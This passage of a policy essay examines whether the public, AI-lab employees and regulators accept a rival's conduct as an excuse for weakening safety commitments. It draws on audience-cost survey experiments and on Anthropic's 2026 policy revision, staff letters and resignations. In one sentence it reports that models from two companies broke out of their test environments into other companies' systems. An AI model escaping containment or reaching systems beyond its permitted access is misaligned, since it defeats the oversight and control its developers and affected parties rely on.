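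Prisoners of war fit this explanation less well. An individual prisoner may have done nothing wrong, yet Chu's respondents still let the enemy's conduct affect how they wanted prisoners treated, possibly because the prisoners belong to the enemy's side and the respondents identify with their own. Americans may also hope that the prospect of retaliation will protect American prisoners. This reasoning is harder to apply to the people an unsafe AI model endangers, because they don't belong to anyone's side.

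Most of the experiments also made the first breach unusually clear. Respondents read that the other party had gerrymandered or that the United States had raised tariffs, and they had no reason to doubt it. Outside a survey, people would also hear the rival's version, and many would never be sure what had happened.

### Judging an AI company

Suppose a company weakens the filters that stop its model from helping people make biological weapons, and explains that a rival did so first. In terms of who gets hurt, this is much closer to burning more coal than to raising a tariff. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer also found no special support for retaliation in kind when it came to biological weapons. The company should expect less sympathy than the 13 points the excuse gained for gerrymandering, and perhaps hardly any.

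The excuse would probably work better for a promise that mainly affects how companies compete. If a company had promised not to seek military contracts and its rivals were winning them, people might see the reversal as a fair response, much as they see a retaliatory tariff. A company therefore has a reason to talk about fair competition even when the commitment it is dropping protects the public. It is uncertain how much this wording would help, because these experiments varied the rival's earlier conduct but not the description of the response.

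The companies' excuses are weaker than the ones in the experiments. Lupu and colleagues told respondents that a rival had already broken a rule, whereas Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. People who accept a rival's past violation as an excuse may not accept a predicted one, although research on mistaken beliefs about political opponents suggests that a frightening prediction can persuade some of them.

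Companies also differ from most of the politicians in these experiments because they made an explicit promise. The politicians broke rules that apply to everyone, and respondents did not hear that they had personally promised to follow them. An explicit promise might make the public stricter, because the company chose its own words, or more lenient, if people see it as one side of a bargain, as Chu's respondents apparently did.

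A company with real evidence of a rival's breach might do better with the public by using that evidence against the rival than by breaking the rule too. Nearly half of Tingley and Tomz's respondents wanted to publicly criticise the country that had broken its word, about 16 times as many as wanted to copy it. More than a third wanted to stop trading with it.

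## What does breaking a promise cost a company?

A company needs an excuse for breaking a promise only if breaking it would otherwise hurt the company. Political scientists have studied the penalty for going back on one's word for three decades, mostly in presidents who threaten war and then back down. Their experiments suggest that leaders face a moderate penalty and can reduce it by giving the right reason. The evidence on AI companies is more limited, and much of it concerns what happened to Anthropic after it dropped its promise to pause.

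### Why a costly promise is believable

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

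This cost can help the leader by making threats more believable to an opponent. Anyone can threaten to fight, but a leader whose own public would punish a bluff has a reason not to bluff. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

The same reasoning applies to safety promises. Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion in lost sales, and breaking its promise to pause would cost $2 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill. The company will break the promise, and outsiders who know these figures won't believe it in the first place. They can believe the promise if breaking it would cost the company $8 billion.

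Now suppose people halve the penalty when a rival has broken a similar promise first. The penalty falls from $8 billion to $4 billion, which no longer gives the company enough reason to pause. If the public readily accepts the excuse, such promises therefore become less believable even before any rival breaks one.

### Presidents who back down

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid threats they might not carry out. The largest costs therefore rarely appear in the historical record. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, the president threatened to intervene, sometimes with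 a show of force or limited military action, and then let the invasion continue. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and how much the United States had at stake.

Under a wide range of conditions, respondents in Tomz's study punished a president for backing down, and they did so more severely after greater escalation. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) puts the penalty in that study at 16 percentage points. It also reports that 72 percent of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's inconsistency, "saying one thing and doing another".

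A safety commitment is usually a promise to hold back, so a threat to fight is an odd model for it. Levy and colleagues tested a closer parallel by adding a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of the story.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
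|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would intervene | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would intervene | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would intervene | Intervened | 53% |
| Would stay out | Intervened | 41% |
| Would stay out | Intervened, citing new information | 51% |

A president who broke a promise to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who had threatened to intervene and did. A president who dropped a threat to intervene scored 22 points lower than one who had promised to stay out and did.

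These penalties may reflect more than a dislike of inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that a president who threatens war and backs down may lose support because some people object to the broken word and others to the threat itself. Experiments that count both together may exaggerate how much people care about consistency.

If the penalties for inconsistency and for making a threat simply add up, the figures from Levy and colleagues allow a rough estimate of each. The president who drops a threat incurs both penalties, which total 22 points. When both presidents intervene, one is penalized only for inconsistency and the other only for making a threat, so the difference between the two penalties is 12 points. The penalty is therefore 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for the threat. On this estimate, people do care about broken promises for their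 own sake, at least when answering a survey.

Making a safety promise may earn a company credit, the opposite of Kertzer and Brutger's second cost. Many people presumably like a promise to hold back dangerous models, so a company that breaks one might keep some of the credit for having made it. It might also lose more than it gained, since the people who liked the promise have the most reason to resent the company for breaking it.

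### When the leader has learned something new

Giving a reason made a large difference in these experiments. In *When Backing Down is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) told some respondents that the president had dropped a threat after receiving new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39 percent approved of this president, compared with 33 percent for one who had stayed out from the beginning. The usual penalty for backing down had disappeared, though the six-point difference could have been chance.

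Levy and colleagues used the same explanation, in which the president had new information about American interests and military experts agreed with the change of course. A president who dropped a threat for this reason did 14 points better than one who had never made it. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, new information raised approval from 41 to 51 percent, close to the 53 percent for one who kept a threat.

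They suggest that the explanation may have helped less in the second case because people had already assumed it. When the story mentioned no new information, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had some after joining a war than after backing away from one. Respondents may also have understood "we will stay out" to mean "for now", in which case joining the war later was hardly a breach.

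Anthropic explained its revision similarly, citing what it had learned since 2023 about testing, politics and its own requirements. This evidence suggests that many people would accept such an explanation, but the researchers had told respondents that the information existed and that experts agreed with the president. Anthropic was reporting its own judgement about its own promise, and outside experts disagreed about whether that judgement was right.

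A broken promise can also make later promises less believable, which was one of the main reasons Levy and colleagues' respondents disapproved. Kim (2019), in *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law*, examined how far this distrust spreads. American respondents read that South Korea had either kept a treaty on prisoners of war or broken it by torturing captured North Korean agents. Those who read about the breach were less confident that South Korea would keep a new treaty protecting historical artefacts in wartime. The breach caused less distrust when the new agreement's subject was less closely related to the old one's. South Koreans expected the damage to spread much more widely than it did.

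If the same is true of companies, a developer that drops a safety promise should expect people to doubt its next safety promise, but not necessarily its promise to keep customers' data private. Its managers may also worry about a general loss of trust that never happens. This could help explain how a company loses its standing with safety researchers while its sales keep growing.

### Promises with room to escape

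Audience costs can discipline only those who make clear promises, which leaders try to avoid. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually wanted to keep their options open, so they warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be, or when. If they later needed to retreat, they could say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a small gesture had fulfilled the threat.

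Safety frameworks leave similar room for interpretation. OpenAI promises "sufficient" safeguards, and Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic's original promise to pause was clearer than most, which is partly why critics could say exactly what the company had abandoned.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that people care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs appeared, the public had usually wanted a hard line from the start, so anger over the broken threat is hard to separate from anger over the softer policy.

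The reaction to Anthropic raises the same difficulty. Someone who thinks companies should stop building more powerful models objects both that Anthropic broke its word and that it is still building them. They would have the second complaint even if Anthropic had never promised anything. Snyder and Borghard's findings are compatible with the experimental ones, since people may dislike inconsistency but care much more about other things. Still, their findings are a good reason not to assume that a 12-point loss in a survey means a 12-point loss in votes, let alone in sales.

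### Which excuses work

Two experiments compared the excuses governments make when they break international rules. For *Strategies of Contestation* (2022), Morse and Pratt asked 2,529 Americans in May 2020 to imagine that a future American government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons, and that an expert body had confirmed the breach. Depending on the version, the government then apologised or renewed its commitment; blamed and fired a junior official; attacked the treaty body or put national interests first; or did not respond.

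All these responses won back some support compared with silence, but none fully repaired the damage. When the government apologised or recommitted to the rules, the share of respondents who thought it likely to break them again fell from over 60 percent to 45 percent. When it attacked the rules or appealed to the national interest, more people believed it looked after its citizens, but fewer expected it to obey the law. The government did best when a later review found that it had not broken the treaty.

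The later experiment is closer to the question of rivals because it includes the claim that special circumstances justify an exception. For *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) told about 2,800 Americans in September 2024 about a foreign government that news reports alleged had invaded a neighbour or imprisoned its opponents. Some respondents read that the government declined to comment. Others read one of three defences: the government denied the allegation, dismissed the rule against such conduct as obsolete, or said that circumstances such as a terrorist threat justified its actions.

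The appeal to circumstances worked best, lowering support for punishment by 0.28 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.16 for a denial. Attacking the rule had no statistically significant effect. Denials made people less certain that the government was guilty, while the appeal to circumstances made them less outraged.

Morse and Pratt then added a reply from a United Nations expert body. When the body answered a denial with evidence, the denial no longer had any effect. When it answered an excuse by saying that the circumstances did not justify the violation, support for punishment recovered by only 0.1, so nearly two-thirds of the excuse's benefit remained. A smaller survey of 285 government officials with foreign policy jobs found a similar pattern.

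"A rival did it first" is an appeal to circumstances. Jared Kaplan made the same kind of appeal when he explained Anthropic's change by saying that "competitors are blazing ahead", as did OpenAI when it said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. Kaplan also offered something close to a denial when he told TIME that Anthropic was not making "any kind of U-turn". Holden Karnofsky's argument that the old promises were badly designed is closer to an attack on the rule. That kind of defence did worst with the public, though specialists may find it the most interesting.

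If companies resemble governments here, an outside body that checks the facts will help most against false denials. It can also establish whether a rival broke a commitment. But it probably won't change the public's feeling that a company under pressure deserves some leniency. The respondents were judging governments accused of killing or imprisoning people, though, and they may feel less outrage to begin with about a company that rewrites a policy.

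### How outsiders judged Anthropic

Anthropic's revision divided people who follow AI policy closely. Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of it, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They liked that Risk Reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, and they valued its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

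They compared the revision with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, or left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came. They preferred an open revision because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow.

They had also expected little from the promise because they doubted that Anthropic would keep it. A broken promise hurts a company's reputation most among people who believed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy, so the broken promise could hardly lower his opinion of the company.

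Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took the breach more seriously in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made future cooperation harder among companies and between companies and governments. He thought outsiders should now treat Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent.

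Mowshowitz did not think that Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the same distinction in remarks Mowshowitz quotes. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people who break promises should still be held accountable. This position is coherent because a company can be right to change course and still owe something to those who trusted it, just as a person who cancels a contract for good reasons may have to pay compensation.

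Anthropic's obligations depend partly on what it gained from the promise. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider regulation. If he is right, counting only the criticism since February 2026 is incomplete, because Anthropic had already benefited for more than two years from a promise it never had to carry out.

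Some outsiders took Anthropic's side. The AI researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 as steps towards an international agreement, but that one was no longer plausible. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

Williams, Freund and Mowshowitz all expected the revision to make other companies less willing to keep burdensome promises. In April, Meta weakened its own promises to stop, but it gave no reason, so its decision doesn't show that their prediction was right.

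Critics can also discourage promises without meaning to. One reader replied to Mowshowitz that OpenAI had never taken safety seriously, yet the safety community was punishing it less for that than it was punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises. A company that sees this may conclude that promising nothing is safest. To avoid this, critics would have to be at least as hard on companies that never make promises.

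### The statement of November 2026

Anthropic still faced criticism nine months after dropping its promise to pause. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited the dropped promise. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed, and in *AISN #86* (November 2026) the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

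These signatures are the clearest sign that breaking the promise did lasting damage to Anthropic's standing among informed people, but the extent of the damage is hard to judge. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can hardly all have regretted the loss of the promise for the same reason. Some may have objected mainly to the race towards self-improving AI, and some had distrusted Anthropic for years. The signatures don't show how many people changed their minds, or what they would have signed if Anthropic had never promised to pause.

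### Sales, shares and polls

Anthropic's revenue meanwhile reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The day after the critical statement appeared, the company went public in the largest share offering on record. It sold about $81 billion of shares, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

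Most customers buy Claude because it does their work well, and many have probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer can also disapprove of a company and still use the best tool for the job, so buying Claude doesn't show that people forgave the company. Investors may punish a company for keeping a promise that safety researchers would punish it for breaking. They may even have welcomed the revision, since a promise to stop developing new models is a risk to future profits.

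No one knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had kept its promise. Its revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but neither the slowdown nor the twelvefold rise is good evidence of whether breaking the promise hurt the company. The share price is not much use either, because its swings would hide any ordinary effect of a damaged reputation. Terrats, in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026), reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week, and by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it.

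Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In the AP-NORC survey *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. It also reported a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

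These answers are about the technology, so they don't show what people think of a company that breaks a promise. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be angry that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, or may agree with Anthropic that one company can't slow the industry, and blame the government instead. General distrust could even protect a company that breaks a promise, because people who expect nothing from AI companies have little trust to lose.

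### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could measure the cost of a broken safety promise directly. Respondents would read about a fictional AI company, so that opinions of Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect the answers, and about a model that might help people make biological weapons. The researchers would randomly vary what the company did:

- It promised to withhold such a model without strong safeguards, and kept the promise.
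- It made the promise, announced a revision months in advance, and then released the model.
- It made the promise and released the model without warning.
- It never made a promise, and released the same model.

Measuring how much a broken promise itself lowers people's opinion of a company requires a comparison with a company that released the same model without ever promising anything. A company that kept its promise also withheld a dangerous model, and people may like it for that alone. Levy and colleagues similarly isolated the effect of a broken promise by comparing presidents whose final actions were the same.

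The researchers would also vary what respondents read about a rival. Some would read nothing, some would read the company's claim that a rival had already broken the same promise, and some would read both that claim and an independent body's confirmation of it. Combining these three versions with the four kinds of conduct produces twelve groups.

The experiment would need about 490 people in each group, or nearly 5,900 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups as large as the eight points that Lupu and colleagues found for ignoring court rulings. Detecting an effect half as large would require almost four times as many people.

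The researchers should ask respondents whether they approve of the company, believe its next safety promise, and want the government to regulate it. Respondents can approve or disapprove without giving anything up, so the researchers should also offer them a real choice, such as a free subscription to either this company's chatbot or a slightly worse one from a competitor. The fictional company would then need a real product, or at least a convincing demonstration.

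If people judge the company that openly revised its promise no more harshly than the one that never promised, then advance notice removes most of the blame. If a rival's confirmed breach removes as much blame from the company that gave no warning, then people accept that breach as an excuse. A further version of the study should replace the confirmed breach with a prediction that a rival will soon break its promise, because that is the excuse AI companies have used.

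## Do employees accept the competition argument?

Anthropic's sales kept growing after it dropped its promise to pause, but it also has to keep its researchers, because a company can't build its next model without them. Rivals compete hard for these people. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees also know what their managers told them a promise meant, and they do much of the work of keeping it. Karnofsky wrote that policies like Anthropic's get most of their effect from people inside the company who take them seriously.

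Employees who reject their company's excuse can argue against it internally, leak documents, sign a public letter or resign. Many of them publicly agree that no company can slow the race alone, but very few have argued that a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. In early 2026, hundreds asked their own employers to keep to a limit that a competitor had set.

### What Anthropic's staff thought they had promised

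Oliver Habryka, the critic who thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, is the main outside witness to what its staff said about that policy. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They said he should hold the company to it. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. According to Habryka, none of them said the promise depended on other companies making similar ones.

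This is one man's memory of private conversations, but there is some written evidence for it. When a critic complained that the first version of the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had only been describing where the policy's lines were and had never claimed that Anthropic wouldn't move them. The policy had always allowed amendments, but someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic would probably have taken his original reply as a reason to rely on the promise.

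Karnofsky could not recall hearing colleagues make the kind of promises Habryka describes, and he asked critics who had promised what. He does wish the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky's own comments were consistent. Employees may have understood the same document differently, and those who took it most literally may have done most of the talking to outsiders.

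Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, gives the most useful testimony. He felt "something like mourning or grief" for the first version while reading drafts of its replacement. He said that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also acknowledged that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thought that talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier had mattered more. His account is more credible than a simple defence of the company would be, because he had little to gain from these admissions.

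Thomas and his colleague Sam Bowman both accept a form of the competition argument. They argued that circumstances had changed and the old promise no longer did much good. Bowman said that Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Neither said that a rival had broken a promise first. Thomas also came close to apologising for the earlier assurances, which is consistent with his justification for the change.

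Anthropic's staff had time to object to the new policy. Thomas says they could follow early discussion of it from January 2025 and read a near-final version for about three months before Anthropic published it. Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of internal debate over whether teams would work as hard towards the new goals without the threat of a delay. It is not publicly known how many employees opposed the change.

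Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the company published version 3.0 of its safety policy. According to Catenaa's *Anthropic Safety Lead Resigns Over Ethics* (2026), Sharma suggested that tension was growing between AI companies' stated values and their decisions. He may have had the draft policy in mind, but his complaint was general, and the timing alone doesn't show that he was protesting the revision.

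### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic bears much more directly on competition. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He announced his departure on 7 September in a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

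That belief is the altruistic form of self-protection, and Coxon described it as the working theory of the people around him. He also addressed the futility argument by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the opportunity to demand different conditions.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". That is also a forecast, and four months is a short time in which to judge a company. But he had also watched colleagues persuade themselves to press ahead, helped by what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If he is right, the staff of a careful company may overestimate how badly its rivals will behave, much as partisans in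 the survey experiments overestimated their opponents' hostility to democracy.

He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. Giving up that money makes his sincerity hard to doubt, even though he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI, but it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate.

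Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He did not say that these reasons justified their behavior. Both men evidently think they can do more good inside Anthropic than outside it, and the company makes a similar argument for developing AI itself.

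The big labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace of development within about a week. Amodei also committed Anthropic, without waiting for other labs, to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Coxon was not the only reason, since models from both companies had recently broken out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, and more than a thousand employees had already signed a statement about the pace of development.

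### A request not to undercut a competitor

The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave employees at other AI companies an unusually clear chance to accept or reject the competition argument. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal would achieve much less if Google or OpenAI agreed to those uses.

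Employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same uses. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that its competitor would yield. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that this could work only while neither company knew the other's position. Their argument resembles Bicchieri's account of why norms fail. The signers believed that the companies might refuse together if each could expect the others to, and they tried to create that expectation by publishing their names.

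The letter had just over 200 signatures on 26 February, about four-fifths of them from Google. It eventually drew nearly 900 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Separately, more than 100 people working on AI at Google asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*). In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government, even though their employers might have welcomed a competitor's trouble.

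The employers only partly listened. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that Altman told his staff in an internal memo that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Google and OpenAI still made their own deals with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over her company's agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint, about the limits and how hastily OpenAI had dealt with them, would apply whether or not a rival was bidding for the contract.

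### Google in 2018 and 2025

Google's staff had confronted the same argument in 2018, when about 4,000 of them, roughly 5% of the parent company's workforce, signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. They wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not make the work any less risky for Google. About a dozen people resigned. After Google let the contract lapse, Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The futility argument was therefore right about the drone footage, but the protest also led Google to promise not to pursue weapons, a promise that lasted almost seven years.

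When Google deleted that promise in February 2025, employees protested much less than they had in 2018. Business Insider reported that employees posted bitter jokes on an internal message board. In April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the change.

Google's staff may have come to accept the competition argument, or they may have concluded that protest no longer worked. Google had been taking defence contracts again for years, and in 2024 it had fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some of those who cared most in 2018 had presumably left. The 2026 letter shows that many of their successors still objected. But even if all 900 signers had worked at Google, they would have made up less than half a percent of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees.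 The share was probably much higher among AI researchers, whom Google would find hardest to replace.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of several frontier developers signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text and an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google.

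The statement includes part of the competition argument. The signers wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. But someone can believe that a lone pause would fail and still think a company must keep its filters against biological weapons. The signers concluded that governments should help everyone slow down together, and they did not suggest that existing promises should lapse in the meantime.

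Seventy of the signers added comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copies from the site. An engineer at Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." A roboticist at OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued. Others saw competition as the problem. One Google engineer thought it led all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, and another worried that Google itself was making the race more dangerous. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes wide disagreement among the signers, one of whom thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

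Employers' attitudes also affected who signed. Amodei signed, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Only 24 percent of the signers on the copied list withheld their names, compared with about half of those who had signed the Pentagon letter when Engadget reported on it. People are presumably less afraid to sign something their boss has signed. Since both Amodei and Coxon, a researcher who soon quit Anthropic in protest, signed the statement, a signature shows very little about whether an employee accepts the company's reasons for racing.

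### Experiments on rivalry and cheating

Laboratory research offers some insight into how employees behave when they aren't making public statements. In *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) compared how people treat rivals and ordinary competitors. They define a rival as an opponent with whom someone has a history that makes winning matter beyond the prize. In their experiments, rivalry made people more willing to use unethical negotiating tactics and to misreport their own performance. They also found that referees in Italian professional football showed more yellow and red cards in matches between rival clubs.

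OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals of this kind. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in the Pentagon dispute he called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". The research suggests that staff at either company might be more willing to cut corners to beat the other than to beat a company they had no feelings about. It doesn't show that they would first look for an excuse in the other company's lapses, because the rivals in these studies hadn't broken any rules.

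In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) tested how people respond when someone else breaks the rules. Students at Carnegie Mellon University solved number puzzles for money and could overstate their scores without anyone checking. In some sessions, an actor stood up after about a minute and claimed to have solved every puzzle, which was obviously impossible. The others cheated more when the actor seemed to be a fellow student, but less when he wore a T-shirt from the nearby University of Pittsburgh, perhaps because they wanted to distinguish themselves from him.

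If that result holds for companies, a breach by a despised competitor might strengthen a lab's standards, while a breach by respected colleagues would weaken them. A rival lab could fit either description. Staff at Anthropic may look down on OpenAI as an institution, but researchers move between the two companies, as Coxon did, and sign the same letters, so they may think of themselves as one profession.

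The 2009 experiment is weak support for any of this because of problems with the data in other papers by Gino and Ariely. Both co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that a journal retracted in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada showed that one of the paper's experiments used fabricated data. Ariely, who had obtained that data from an insurance company, denies fabricating it. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of tampering in four papers by Gino and various co-authors. Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, but its finding needs confirmation from an independent team. Kilduff's co-author Galinsky also co-wrote one of the four, but the allegations about that paper concerned Gino's conduct and did not extend to the 2016 rivalry study.

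### The employees nobody hears from

Employees who resign in protest get more news coverage than those who accept their company's reasoning and keep working. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign the July statement. They may have disagreed with it, been busy, been wary of publicity, or thought it too mild. The employees who publicly defended the revised policy are no more typical, since they chose to speak and have a stake in the company's success. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

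A less obvious bias works in the other direction. People who reject the competition argument are unlikely to join a frontier developer, and more likely to leave if they do, so those who remain will accept it more often than equally well-informed people elsewhere. A poll of current staff could therefore find broad agreement even if the argument had driven many good researchers away.

Only an anonymous survey run by outsiders could reveal much more about what employees think. About 360 randomly chosen replies would be enough to estimate opinion at a company of Anthropic's size to within five percentage points. Getting a representative group to reply would be harder. Suppose 20 percent of employees reject the argument, and 60 percent of them answer the survey, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Then 43 percent of the answers would come from people who reject it, more than twice their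 real share. The researchers would need to follow up with people who didn't reply, and to include former employees.

Researchers should first ask employees what they believed the company had promised when they joined, before any question mentions rivals. Each person could then judge several short cases, since few developers have enough staff to give each case to a separate group. The cases would randomly vary the rival's conduct (a confirmed breach, a predicted one, or none) and the promise at issue, such as a pause, a misuse filter or a limit on military use. The survey should also ask employees what they would do if they disapproved, including whether they would leave before their shares vested. It should also ask what proportion of their colleagues they think would agree with them, because some may stay quiet in the mistaken belief that everyone else accepts the argument.

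## Do regulators and courts accept the competition argument?

The rules that regulators and judges apply depend on whether a company openly rewrote a voluntary policy, broke a policy still in force, or broke a legal duty. In California, a company may cite its rivals as the reason for rewriting its policy, and no official has to approve the reason. But state law has no exception for a company that breaks its policy or a legal duty because a rival did so first.

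### Rewriting a policy openly

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, which safeguards they apply and how they use outside evaluators. Each company decides how strict to be. According to an analysis written for the Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

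A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Legislature did not say what counts as an adequate justification, so Jared Kaplan's remark that "competitors are blazing ahead" would presumably be enough. A company can therefore lawfully weaken its own standard if it discloses the change, and the Legislature did not clearly require it to do so before acting on the change.

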